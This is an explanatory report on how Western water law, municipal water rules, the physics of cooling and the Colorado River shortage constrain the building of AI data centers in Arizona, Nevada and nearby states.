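# Water rights and drought as limits on data center growth in the American Southwest

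## Western water rights and the water a data center uses

Almost all the electricity a data center's computers use turns into heat, which the operator can remove cheaply by evaporating water. In the American Southwest, where developers plan many gigawatts of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), farmers, cities, tribes and irrigation districts already hold legal rights to most of the water. The Colorado River supplies 40 million people in seven states and Mexico, and in nearly every year entitlements to its water exceed what the river system produces, according to *Colorado River Shortage*, an explainer from the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University. The river's two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were near record lows in early December 2026.

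Water scarcity could prevent data centers from being built, or it could lead companies to change cooling systems, delay projects, pay more or build in different towns. Distinguishing between these outcomes requires some water law and a calculation of how much water it takes to remove a data center's heat. Both use the acre-foot, the volume that covers an acre to a depth of one foot (325,851 gallons, or about 1,233 cubic metres).

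### First in time, first in right

Most western states allocate their rivers by prior appropriation. Under this doctrine, a person acquires a right by taking water from a stream and putting it to use, and the right carries the date of that first use. Hockaday and Ormerod (2020), in the University of Nevada guide *Western Water Law*, call older rights senior and later ones junior. In a shortage, senior holders receive their full amount before junior holders receive any. Location along the stream doesn't affect this order, so a junior user upstream may have to let water flow past to a senior user downstream.

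Suppose a stream normally yields 9,000 acre-feet a year and three users hold rights to all of it. A drought then reduces the flow to 6,000.

| User | Date of right | Right (acre-feet) | Received in the drought | Received if all took an equal percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 1890 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,333 |
| Town | 1925 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,667 |
| Factory | 1985 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,000 |

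The state official in charge of the stream fills the oldest right first. The farm takes its full 5,000 acre-feet, and the town, which is next, gets the remaining 1,000, well under half of its right. The factory gets nothing and has to shut or find water elsewhere, even if it earns more from an acre-foot than the farm does. It keeps its legal right, which Hockaday and Ormerod call "paper water" to distinguish it from "wet water", the amount that physically arrives in a given year.

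A tribe's federal reserved water right dates from the founding of its reservation, so it can have priority over the rights of farms and cities that began diverting water long before the tribe did.

The doctrine also requires beneficial use. A right covers only the water needed for its stated purpose, such as farming, mining, industry or city supply, and an owner who leaves part of the allocation unused for five years may forfeit that part. A farmer who saves water without a buyer for it therefore risks losing the right to it.

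But owners can often find a buyer. They can sell a right apart from the land, as the American Ground Water Trust notes, and the buyer keeps the old date. In the example, the factory has the lowest priority, but it can buy 1,500 acre-feet of the farm's 1890 right. It then keeps running through the drought, the farm fallows some fields, and the town still gets its 1,000 acre-feet. This matters a good deal for AI companies, which have a lot of money but, as newcomers, are among the most junior users.

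A water right can be sold only if the sale does not interfere with anyone else's appropriation, according to Penn State's course text *Doctrine of Prior Appropriation*. The effect of this condition depends on the difference between withdrawal, which is all the water a user takes, and consumptive use, which is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Suppose a farmer withdraws 1,000 acre-feet, the crops consume 600, and 400 drain back to the stream, where a neighbour has a right to them. A data center that bought the whole right and evaporated three-quarters of the water would return only 250 acre-feet, leaving the neighbour 150 short. Western regulators therefore usually let the seller transfer no more than the historic consumptive use, here 600 acre-feet. The data center could then withdraw 800 acre-feet, evaporate 600 and return 200.

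Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that American data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other customers of public water systems. They applied the 75% figure to several companies that do not report their share. For the operators whose share they could specify, it ranges from 72% to 91%.

Groundwater follows different rules. Nineteenth-century courts could not tell where underground water went and tended to treat it as part of the land above it. States later departed from that approach in different ways. Nevada and New Mexico brought groundwater under prior appropriation, so a state engineer issues dated permits for wells, and a newcomer to a fully allocated basin generally has to buy an existing right. California lets landowners above an aquifer share it, with local agencies now limiting pumping in the most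 strained basins. (For rivers, California recognises both appropriative rights and riparian rights, which belong to land on the bank.) Arizona regulates pumping inside its Active Management Areas, and outside them a landowner can mostly pump whatever counts as reasonable use, with few state permits, as the Compute Law Blog's *Arizona groundwater and water supply for AI data centers* explains. Users there have no priority dates, so if a large new well lowers the water table under an older one, the older user may have little recourse.

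### The data center as somebody's customer

Hardly any data centers hold a water right with its own priority date. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimated in *Data Centers and Water* that public water systems supply 97% of the water American data centers use on site. A few sites pump their own groundwater, but the Service could not identify any operating commercial data center in the country that draws its own supply from a river or lake.

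A developer that wanted a private river supply would have to acquire a water right, obtain permits, build an intake and treat the water so that it does not corrode or clog the cooling equipment. Connecting to a city main takes fewer steps, since the water is already treated and the city is responsible for complying with water-rights law. Irrigation districts are another possible source because they hold large and often senior rights. Some developers may also try to convert irrigation water from federal projects to industrial use.

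An Idaho law works through prior appropriation by declaring data center water use in conflict with the public interest when the state considers new rights or transfers. Anderson and Stellato, in *Thirst for Data*, regard it as a model that other western states could copy. But they point out that many data centers use municipal water that a city appropriated long ago, so a test applied to new appropriations would not affect them.

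A data center's exposure to drought therefore depends mostly on its water supplier. Phoenix and Tucson both have contracts for Colorado River water delivered through the Central Arizona Project, a canal whose supplies are among the first to be cut in a shortage. Phoenix treats river water and delivers it directly to customers. Wilson (2026), in *City of Phoenix and Large Commercial Water Users*, describes it as "an almost 100% surface water city" that would face physical, legal and policy obstacles in going back to wells. Tucson pumps groundwater and uses its river water to refill the aquifer. A deep cut in Colorado River supplies would force Phoenix to rearrange its deliveries within the year, and the city has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on mains and pumps that can carry Salt and Verde River water to neighbourhoods that used to depend on the Colorado. Tucson would still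 be able to supply its customers after the same cut, but its water table would later be lower.

Water suppliers also set their own terms. In many states a public water system must serve anyone in its area if it has the capacity and the water rights, although some states let utilities attach conditions or decline certain uses. By September 2025 the Morrison Institute, also at Arizona State, had counted ten municipal providers in Arizona with rules to limit demand from new large users. Phoenix requires a conservation plan from anyone who will use 250,000 gallons a day. At 500,000 gallons a day, the customer must also meet at least 30% of its consumptive demand with recycled or conserved water, and its demand must fit within the city's available supply.

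Tucson's rules are stricter. Under the City of Tucson's *Ordinance No. 12188* (2025), a new customer who expects to use at least 7.48 million gallons a month, which the Arizona Daily Star converts to about 275 acre-feet a year, needs a vote of the mayor and council. The city reviews whether the economic benefit justifies the water use, which prior appropriation does not consider in deciding whose supply is cut first. The applicant should normally agree to offset at least 30% of its use with reclaimed water, meaning treated wastewater. The city also considers whether the applicant will transfer rights to a physical water supply large enough to offset all of its use. A customer who exceeds the approved volume by more than 20% in a year can lose service, and fines for repeated or long-running violations reach twenty times the monthly charge for the water in question.

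### From heat to acre-feet

Physics gives a rough estimate of the water needed to remove a data center's heat by evaporation. One kilowatt-hour of electricity becomes 3.6 megajoules of heat, and evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30°C absorbs 2.43 megajoules. Each kilowatt-hour of heat therefore evaporates 1.48 kilograms of water, or about 1.5 litres.

A data center also has to shed the heat from its fans, pumps, chillers and power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing comes with 0.2 kilowatt-hours of overhead, and removing all 1.2 kilowatt-hours of heat by evaporation would take 1.2 × 1.48, or about 1.8 litres of water.

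Water use at real sites can be higher or lower than this figure. Some heat warms the air instead of evaporating water, and many operators can switch off evaporation in cool weather. But minerals build up in cooling towers as the water evaporates, so operators have to drain and replace some of it regularly, which raises the withdrawal above the amount that evaporates.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a data center uses on site per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. It excludes the water that power plants use. A computing load of 100 megawatts (MW) running all year consumes 876 million kilowatt-hours. At a WUE of 1.8, the data center would use 1.58 billion litres of water that year, which is 1,280 acre-feet, or an average of 1.14 million gallons a day.

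The 100 MW here is computing load, but developers often announce a campus's total power instead. For such cases, *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) divides the site's electricity by its PUE before applying the WUE. A campus with a total power of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.25 has a computing load of 80 MW, and at the same WUE it would use about 1,020 acre-feet.

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, shows that the international standard for WUE allows two versions, one that counts all the water entering a site and another that subtracts certain water leaving it. If a WUE of 1.8 refers to consumption, a site that evaporates 75% of its intake has to withdraw about 1,700 acre-feet to consume 1,280. If it refers to intake, the same site withdraws 1,280 acre-feet and consumes only 960. Companies do not always disclose which version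 they use.

The WUE itself is the larger source of uncertainty. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a range of 0.09 to 1.80 for hyperscale sites, the very large ones that the biggest technology companies run, and 1.99 to 4.00 for traditional evaporative systems. Masanet found that published forecasts of the 2030 American average range from 0.22, which assumes a broad shift to advanced liquid cooling, to 2.5.

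| WUE (litres per kWh) | What the figure represents | Acre-feet a year for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest of five hyperscale operators in 2024 (Han and colleagues) | 70 |
| 0.22 | Lowest forecast of the US average in 2030 (Masanet) | 160 |
| 1.36 | Highest of the same five operators in 2024 (Han and colleagues) | 970 |
| 1.80 | Top of the hyperscale range (*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*) | 1,280 |
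| 2.50 | Highest forecast of the US average in 2030 (Masanet) | 1,780 |
| 4.00 | Top of the traditional evaporative range (*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*) | 2,840 |

The 1,280 acre-feet figure therefore applies to a site that evaporates water nearly all the time, and many new sites will use far less. Water use per megawatt depends most on the cooling system, so a figure that doesn't name the system is incomplete. The term "closed loop" doesn't identify it, because the term describes only the sealed circuit that carries heat away from the servers. The operator may still evaporate water to get rid of that heat, as Bean (2026) told New Mexico legislators in *Water and Datacenters*. Masanet estimates that filling a sealed cooling loop for a 100 MW site takes at most 1.5 million litres, about a thousandth of what the evaporative site uses in a year.

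An average Arizona household uses about 108,617 gallons of water a year, or a third of an acre-foot, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *City of Phoenix implements water conservation requirements for major water users*. The 100 MW site with evaporative cooling uses as much as about 3,800 such households, or a town of nearly 10,000 people at 2.5 people per household. The Congressional Research Service cites a lower estimate from the International Energy Agency, which equates the water use of a 100 MW American data center with that of 2,600 households. If those households used as much water as Arizona's average, the data center's WUE would be about 1.2.

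These comparisons somewhat understate the data center's relative consumption, because cities recover most of the water that people use indoors. In Phoenix, single-family homes use 27% of all water deliveries outdoors and 21% indoors. If all the outdoor water evaporates and the city recovers all the indoor water, such a home consumes a bit over half of what it receives, and the site consumes as much water as 6,800 such homes.

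The same site uses little water compared with farming. The Water Resources Research Center's *Rural Industrial Water Users* (2026), from the University of Arizona, puts feedlots and dairies in the Phoenix and Prescott areas at 0.03 acre-feet per animal, so 1,280 acre-feet would supply about 43,000 cattle. Data centers use more water per acre, averaging 6.3 acre-feet in Arizona compared with 1.4 for feedlots and dairies, but farming covers far more land. Agriculture around Phoenix uses about 580,000 acre-feet a year, according to Phoenix New Times, which is enough for some 450 evaporatively cooled sites of this size, or 45 gigawatts of computing. All the data centers in the United States together used about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, less than a tenth of what those farms use in a year.

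Not all of that farm water could be moved to data centers, and limiting transfers to consumptive use would reduce the amount further. But in a region with this much irrigation, a wealthy buyer could still find water to buy.

A site with a WUE of 1.8 reaches Phoenix's lower water-use threshold, and Tucson's, at about 22 MW of computing. It reaches Phoenix's upper threshold at 44 MW. A site with a WUE of 0.10 could grow to almost 400 MW before Phoenix required a conservation plan. Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, limits data centers to 115 gallons a day per thousand square feet under a 2015 policy that Circle of Blue describes. The evaporative 100 MW site would need nearly 10 million square feet of floor space to run on that allowance alone.

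Annual totals also hide demand on the hottest day of the year, which matters to the water supplier. Han and colleagues put peak daily use at many data centers at around six times the average, and sometimes more than ten times. They estimate that a 100 MW load with evaporative cooling needs between 0.5 and 2.5 million gallons a day of reserved capacity, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. In the most recent federal survey they could find, from 2006, systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people had an average of 3.86 million gallons a day of spare capacity. The survey is old, but a single site could use up the spare capacity of a fair-sized city's treatment plants, regardless of the city's rights to river water.

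### When water is a hard constraint

A hard constraint is a limit that developers can't remove by paying a price they would accept or by using an available cooling design. Water doesn't easily meet either condition.

The factory in the example had no water in the drought and solved the problem by buying an older right. Pipes and treatment plants cost more. Han and colleagues value all the new water capacity that American data centers would need through 2030 at $7 billion to $58 billion, if water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level. They call this modest beside what the AI industry is investing. Even with enough money, building this capacity can take years, which is a serious delay but not a hard constraint. One Indiana district is spending more than $1 billion over about six years on new water supply and wastewater works. A large data center there may not run at full capacity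 until its allocation of 8 million gallons a day arrives, which Han and colleagues expect in 2031.

An operator can also design a data center to release its heat to the air without evaporating water, but this uses more electricity. Water becomes a hard constraint only where this option also fails, for example because the site cannot get the extra power on the hottest afternoons or because the power plant supplying it needs water that nobody will sell.

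Political refusals are harder to classify. A council that rejects a data center campus over its water use, but would have accepted a dry-cooled version, has in effect imposed a design requirement. If it would have rejected every version, the refusal ends the project, but noise, electricity bills or distrust of the developer may have mattered as much as water.

A planned campus can be stopped, moved, delayed, redesigned or unaffected. "Stopped" means that the developer gives up and builds no equivalent capacity elsewhere. "Moved" means that the developer does build it elsewhere, so the region loses capacity but the national total does not fall. "Delayed" means that the campus opens at the same site but later than it would have without the water problem. "Redesigned" means that the project keeps its site but changes its cooling system or water source. "Unaffected" means that the project goes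 ahead as planned or changes only for reasons unrelated to water. The outcomes can overlap, since a new cooling design often delays the opening by a year.

Only a stopped project can be evidence that water is a hard constraint, and only if neither paying more for water nor changing the design would have let it proceed. Public records tend to miss some of the milder effects, such as when a developer prices the water in a basin and goes to another state without filing an application. Han and colleagues describe a similar gap when a utility has no spare capacity and the operator turns to dry cooling. Public discussion then tends to put the project's water demand at zero, even though the shortage determined the design.

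## Cooling a data center in the desert without evaporating water

In cool climates, a data center can release its heat through large outdoor radiators without evaporating any water. On a summer afternoon in Phoenix, however, the air can be hotter than the liquid that cools the chips, so a radiator would warm the liquid. The operator then needs refrigeration, which uses electricity when the grid has the least spare capacity.

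### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled AI server, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips and absorbs their heat. In many designs, the coolant passes this heat to a second liquid loop, which carries it out of the server hall. Equipment outside the hall then releases the heat to the air, and the type of equipment largely determines how much water the site uses.

A dry cooler is a radiator with fans. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler material, so the liquid can't leave the radiator colder than the outside air, and in practice it leaves a few degrees warmer. Engineers call this gap the approach temperature. Masanet uses a rule of thumb of 5°C, so a dry cooler can supply coolant at 45°C as long as the air is no warmer than 40°C (104°F).

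Evaporation can cool air to the wet-bulb temperature, which in a dry climate is far below the ordinary air temperature. *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* (Mokkapati and Das, 2026) compares cooling systems at twelve western sites. For El Paso, it uses a peak design temperature of 101.9°F (38.8°C), with a wet-bulb temperature of only about 63°F (17°C). Evaporative cooling therefore works especially well in the desert, where water is scarce.

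A hybrid system uses dry coolers for most of the year and adds evaporation in hot weather, for example by spraying mist into the incoming air. Engineers often call this adiabatic cooling. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that uses a compressor to move heat from the coolant into something hotter. An air-cooled chiller releases that heat to the air without using water, while a water-cooled chiller usually sends it to an evaporative cooling tower.

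### A 118°F afternoon in Phoenix

The chip maker NVIDIA designed its newest AI servers, the Rubin generation, to accept coolant at up to 45°C (113°F). According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant leaves the chips at about 55°C. On a 118°F (48°C) afternoon, a dry cooler that can cool the liquid to within 5°C of the air temperature could bring it down to 53°C, which removes a fifth of the heat. A chiller would have to remove the rest to bring the coolant back to 45°C.

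Hotter coolant could avoid this. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, cite a claim by the supplier Frore Systems that its cold plates can operate with coolant at 53°C, which would be just warm enough for a dry cooler on the same afternoon. In the paper's own model, coolant at 49°C lets dry coolers work without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone.

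Many existing AI servers are harder to cool. Han and colleagues note that air still carries away about 20% or more of the heat in liquid-cooled AI racks, and that air-cooled equipment needs a cooler supply, around 29°C. Rubin servers have no fans, so a building that contains only Rubin servers avoids this problem. A building with mixed equipment still needs chillers or evaporation for part of its load through much of a Phoenix summer.

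Phoenix is hotter than 107.1°F for about 2% of the year (175 hours) and hotter than 111.2°F for 0.4% (35 hours), according to the design temperatures that Mokkapati and Das use. If the outdoor air must be at least 5°C cooler than 45°C (113°F) coolant, chillers start at 104°F and so run for more than 175 hours a year. Mokkapati and Das allow a gap as small as 2°F (1.1°C) and suggest that 45°C coolant would probably make dry cooling feasible at Phoenix's design temperatures. But at 111.2°F the gap is 1.8°F, slightly below their minimum. NVIDIA expects chillers to run for "maybe 1% of the year" (88 hours) in some climates, but names Phoenix as a difficult location.

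The operator has to buy chillers and reserve enough electricity for them, even if they run for only a few hours. The minimum work a chiller needs to remove a unit of heat is the temperature difference it has to overcome divided by the absolute temperature on the cold side. To make 45°C coolant on a 48°C afternoon, the refrigerant might absorb heat at 40°C (313 kelvin) and release it at 60°C, so the minimum work is 20/313, or about 6% of the heat. If a real chiller needs twice the minimum, it draws 13 kW to remove 100 kW of heat. It would draw 31 kW to make 20°C coolant, with the refrigerant absorbing heat at 15°C and still releasing it at 60°C. Warm coolant saves a lot of power even on days when the chillers have to run.

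Zhang and colleagues model a PUE of about 1.07 for an efficient dry-cooled site when no chillers run. Chiller power raises this to roughly 1.20 on the 48°C afternoon, or 1.17 if the dry cooler first removes a fifth of the heat. With 20°C coolant, the PUE would be about 1.38.

### Comparing the cooling systems

Over a whole year, dry cooling can be as energy-efficient as evaporative cooling. Zhang and colleagues found a lower annual PUE for dry cooling in 76% of their combinations of climate and coolant temperature. Their evaporative system uses extra energy because it runs its spray pumps whenever the air is above freezing, and many of their climates are much cooler than Phoenix. But Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) also supports the finding with measurements from operating data centers in several climates. It concludes that design and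 operation affect efficiency more than the type of cooling does.

Evidence from Nevada is less favourable. Han and colleagues compare two data centers there that belong to the same company. The one that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling has an annual PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the other's. The sites may differ in other ways, such as the age of their equipment, so cooling may not explain the whole gap.

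Cooling without evaporation has been Microsoft's standard for new data center designs since August 2024. These designs circulate coolant in a sealed loop and release the heat through air-cooled chillers. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design next generation datacenters consume zero water for cooling* (2024) acknowledges that this raises PUE, but predicts only a "nominal" increase in annual energy use because the chillers can work with warmer water. The company chose Phoenix and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, for pilots in 2026, and more sites should start opening in late 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's upcoming data centers to use closed loop zero water evaporation design*.

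The Phoenix pilot could show how much extra power the design needs in extreme heat. Axios' *Microsoft points to lower water use in AI era* (2026) covers the company's June 2026 update on its cooling systems but includes no measurements from the pilot. The prediction about annual energy doesn't show how much extra power the design needs on the hottest afternoons, because the increase can be large then even if it is small over the year.

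There is little recent evidence on capital cost. Mokkapati and Das leave it out, but their model shows why dry cooling costs more in hot places. Las Vegas would need about 20 cooling units for a 10 MW site even at the mildest of its three design temperatures, more than twice as many as any feasible site would need. An older trade article, Mission Critical's *Data center chiller TCO*, puts the cost of a complete air-cooled chiller plant 35% below that of a water-cooled one, because the air-cooled plant needs no towers or associated pumps and pipes. That comparison uses San Francisco prices and a plant for only about 4 MW of heat.

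Evaporative systems can also require new public waterworks. Han and colleagues estimate that these cost $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day of capacity. The table applies that range to a 100 MW computing load. Its figures for the hot afternoon are the rough estimates above.

| System | WUE (litres per kWh) | Annual PUE | PUE at 48°C, estimated | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
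| Cooling towers | 1.55 at one operator's evaporative sites (Han and colleagues) | 1.07–1.18, modelled (Zhang and colleagues) | About 1.08 with warm coolant | Towers, plus $25–100 million for water capacity |
| Dry coolers with evaporation in hot weather | 0.1–0.2 at operators that mainly use them (Han and colleagues) | 1.08–1.14 at two large operators in that range (Han and colleagues) | Between 1.08 and 1.20 with warm coolant | Coolers and sprays, plus $10–40 million for water capacity |
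| Dry coolers with chillers in hot weather | Near zero | 1.07–1.19, modelled (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.17–1.20 with 45°C coolant | Coolers and chillers, with little new water capacity |
| Air-cooled chillers | Near zero | Higher than evaporative designs, by an unstated amount (Microsoft) | About 1.38 with 20°C coolant | 35% below a water-cooled chiller plant (Mission Critical) |

Water and electricity bills hardly affect the choice between dry and hybrid cooling. Mokkapati and Das estimate that dry cooling for a 10 MW site in El Paso costs about $25,400 a year less to run than hybrid cooling, the largest difference they found in either direction. The lead author works for a cooling manufacturer, whose private software produced the results, but even several times that amount would be small for a data center. Their calculation leaves out charges for peak electricity demand, which matter more.

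### The cost in computing power

Grid connections limit how much power many data centers can draw, so electricity that runs chillers is not available for computers. Suppose a site has a 500 MW connection and evaporative cooling gives it a PUE of 1.15 on the hottest afternoon. It can then run 500/1.15, or 435 MW, of computing. If dry cooling raises the PUE to 1.25, this falls to 400 MW, a loss of 8%.

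Those two PUE values are illustrative, but other evidence gives similar results.

| Basis | PUE with evaporation | PUE without evaporation | Computing power on 500 MW | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 1.15 | 1.25 | 435 MW falls to 400 MW | 8% |
| Annual gap between the Nevada sites, applied to 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.22–1.27 | 435 MW falls to 395–409 MW | 6–9% |
| Estimate for 45°C coolant in 48°C air | 1.08 | 1.17–1.20 | 463 MW falls to 417–427 MW | 8–10% |

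Han and colleagues cite a technology company's statement that evaporative cooling at its new Louisiana campuses reduces electricity demand by 25% to 35% during summer peaks. This figure probably describes the cooling equipment alone. Elsewhere Han and colleagues give a range of 10% to 35% for coolers in peak summer conditions, and Mokkapati and Das found a median annual saving of 30% in the electricity used to release heat outdoors. If cooling accounts for 0.10 of the 1.15 PUE, a 25% to 35% saving on that part implies that dry cooling would reduce computing by only 3% to 4%. If the company's figure instead covered the whole site's electricity, a dry-cooled version of the 435 MW site could run only 283 to 326 MW.

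Mokkapati and Das also mention a 3 MW difference in peak demand between dry and hybrid cooling at a 10 MW site, which would add 0.3 to the PUE. This is hard to reconcile with their annual results, in which the dry coolers in El Paso use at most 841 megawatt-hours a year. A 3 MW load would use that much in less than 12 days.

PUE also doesn't reflect the extra power that servers draw with warmer coolant, because it counts that power as computing. Chips leak more current as they get hotter, and Zhang and colleagues estimate from tests on one server that its power use rises by 0.28% for each degree Celsius. They find that evaporative cooling can supply 33°C coolant in nearly any climate without chillers. With 45°C coolant, a server would draw about 3% more power for the same work than it would at 33°C. NVIDIA says its processors keep their full performance at 45°C, but Zhang and colleagues say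 it is unclear whether Rubin chips also avoid the increase in power.

An operator could avoid giving up 8% of its computing all year by installing 435 MW of computers and slowing some of them down on the hottest afternoons. If it lost 35 MW for 175 hours, it would give up less than 0.2% of the year's computing. It could also keep every computer running with about 44 MW of extra electricity from on-site generators. The 8% loss is permanent only if the operator installs fewer computers so that the site never exceeds its grid limit.

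Dry cooling in Phoenix has a noticeable cost, but it would not stop a well-funded AI project. The developer of Project Blue near Tucson has already switched its plans to air cooling, and developers in southern Nevada face restrictions on evaporative systems. Even where the extra power that dry cooling needs at peak is unavailable, water is not a hard constraint if customers can accept slower computing for a few days a year.

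### Water demand on the hottest day

Hybrid cooling avoids much of the power penalty while using little water over the year, but it uses that water in the hottest weather, when households also use the most. Han and colleagues point out that cities have to size pumps, mains and treatment plants for the day of highest demand.

In planning figures for a 100 MW computing load, a site with cooling towers and a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour consumes about 850 acre-feet a year and needs a peak supply of about 2.5 million gallons a day. Hybrid cooling with a WUE of 0.15 cuts annual consumption by seven-eighths, to 107 acre-feet, but cuts the peak supply needed by only 60%, to about 1 million gallons a day. A hybrid site using all of a 500 MW grid connection would need a peak supply of over 4 million gallons a day, more than the average spare treatment capacity of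 a fair-sized city's water system in the 2006 federal survey.

Water records show this pattern at a large data center in Iowa. It used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average month, and Han and colleagues estimate that its peak day reached at least 6.5 times the average. Although it used little water in cool months, it was the largest customer of the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works, over the whole of 2024 and 2025. The utility had announced in 2022 that it would consider more data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak water use.

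Phoenix has a longer hot season than Iowa, so a hybrid site there would use water on more days. Han and colleagues report that such systems typically evaporate water for 5% to 15% of the year, but for up to 40% in hotter climates. The Phoenix site would use more water annually than the Iowa site, and its peak daily water use would stand out less from its average, though the city would still have to supply that peak.

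Their highest estimate, more than 5 million gallons a day for 100 MW in a hot climate, is doubtful. They support it with monthly WUE measurements above 9 litres per kilowatt-hour in Arizona, about five times the water needed to remove all of a site's heat by evaporation. Hot, dry air can raise water use somewhat, but the highest annual value in the model by Zhang and colleagues is 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour. The Arizona measurements must reflect something besides efficient cooling, such as heavy draining of the towers or a metering problem, so they are a poor guide to new sites.

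Storage tanks can cover a few hours of high demand but not a heatwave that lasts for weeks. A site with both chillers and evaporative cooling could run the chillers when the city is short of water and evaporate water when the grid is short of power, as Han and colleagues recommend, but on the worst afternoons both may be short at once.

### "Closed loop" and "zero water"

A cooling system can evaporate water even when both its indoor and outdoor loops are sealed. The evaporative system that Zhang and colleagues model keeps its coolant inside a sealed coil but sprays water over the outside, consuming between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

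The Indiana data center that is waiting for 8 million gallons a day also has a "closed-loop" system. Its operator expects to use no cooling water for most of the year, and Han and colleagues estimate its average demand at no more than 1.27 million gallons a day. The operator reserved more than six times that amount for evaporative cooling on hot days.

A "zero water" claim often covers only part of a company's operations. Microsoft's claim applies to its newest AI designs during normal operation, after the initial filling. Axios reported that some of the company's other data centers in Phoenix evaporate water when the temperature exceeds roughly 85°F. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that requested 700,000 gallons a day at peak, about 30 times its average use of 23,000 gallons. Han and colleagues explain that an AI data center in Wisconsin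 with the same figures needs this water for its non-AI servers, for at most 480 hours a year.

NVIDIA has a reference design for cooling without evaporating water, which other companies may adapt. It estimates that dry coolers in favourable climates can save the 2.6 million gallons per megawatt that cooling towers use each year. That is a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the figure is a reasonable baseline for cooling towers. In Phoenix the design could still avoid evaporation, but only with air-cooled chillers, hotter coolant or less computing on the hottest days.

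A small amount of water can make those chillers more efficient. PeakPlus' *Contextualizing Data Center Water Use* gives a vendor estimate that a 40 MW site in Phoenix would need 1.8 million gallons a year to keep the air entering its chillers at or below 110°F. This is under 6 acre-feet, around 1% of what the same load would use with full evaporation at a WUE of 1.8. The site would not qualify as zero-water, but its annual use would hardly matter to a large city.

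Regulators can avoid these terms by setting a numerical limit. A Colorado bill that failed in 2026 would have set a WUE standard of 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to Bean. A hybrid site with a WUE of 0.15 would meet that standard but could still need a million gallons of water per 100 MW of computing on the hottest day. Two California measures that Bean describes, AB 2619 and AB 2469, address this by covering a data center's expected maximum daily water use as well as its average.

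## The Colorado River shortage and the federal rules for 2027 and 2028

Data centers in Phoenix, Tucson and Las Vegas mostly buy water from utilities that take much of their supply from the Colorado River. In August 2026 the federal government cut the river water available to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) by a sixth for 2027 and 2028. About 60% of that cut falls on Arizona, mostly on the Central Arizona Project (CAP), the canal that serves Phoenix and Tucson. The rules that follow in 2029 could require much larger cuts.

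### A river smaller than its allocations

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divided the river at Lee Ferry, in northern Arizona just below today's Lake Powell. It gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin. The United States promised Mexico another 1.5 maf a year in a 1944 treaty, bringing the total commitments to 16.5 maf a year.

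Hydrologists measure the supply as natural flow, an estimate of how much water would pass Lee Ferry if nobody upstream stored or consumed any. In *Think Natural Flows Will Rebound in the Colorado River Basin*, Overpeck and Udall (2025) estimated that it averaged 12.2 maf over the previous 26 years. They updated their work in the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), published in December, and found that natural flow this century is 21% below the twentieth-century average. It averaged 10.3 maf over the last seven years, 32% below the twentieth-century average.

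| | maf a year |
|---|---|
| Commitments to the two basins and Mexico | 16.5 |
| Natural flow, twentieth-century average (implied by the percentages) | 15.1 |
| Natural flow this century (implied by the percentages) | 12.0 |
| Natural flow, last seven years | 10.3 |

The commitments exceeded the average flow even in the twentieth century. This caused little trouble then because the Upper Basin never used its full share, and it still uses only about 4 to 4.5 maf a year. But at a flow of 10.3 maf, the Upper Basin's use leaves about 6 maf for the Lower Basin and Mexico, which together have rights to 9 maf.

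Udall and Overpeck's earlier work linked the decline to rising temperatures, which dry out soils and plants so that less snowmelt reaches the river. They now also see a new, sharp fall in precipitation. A run of wet winters could reverse the fall in precipitation but not the warming, so flows are unlikely to return to last century's levels.

The winter of 2025–2026 brought the smallest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. From April to July, when most of the snow melts, Lake Powell received 1.14 million acre-feet (maf), or 18% of the average for 1991–2020. In August it received about 1,000 acre-feet, which rounds to 0% of average. The Bureau of Reclamation's *September 2026 Most Probable 24-Month Study* (2026) forecast 3.52 maf for the whole water year (October to September), or 37% of average. These inflow figures are lower than natural flow because they exclude the water that people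 upstream consume.

### Reservoir levels and projections

Water users can consume more than the river supplies as long as the reservoirs can cover the difference. Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, stores water leaving the Upper Basin. Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam, supplies the Lower Basin and Mexico. According to the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), the two reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet in August 2026, the lowest total since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

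At the end of September, Lake Powell stood at 3,518 feet above sea level and Lake Mead at 1,038 feet, according to federal energy data reported in *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (Trapnell, 2026). By late November, heavy autumn storms had added about 1.3 million acre-feet to Lake Powell and raised it by about 23 feet, according to *Colorado River Floods Lift Lake Powell 23 Feet* (Focal News, 2026). Lake Mead rose by more than 4 feet. Lake Powell was then 28% full and Lake Mead 27% full, and both were still lower than a year earlier.

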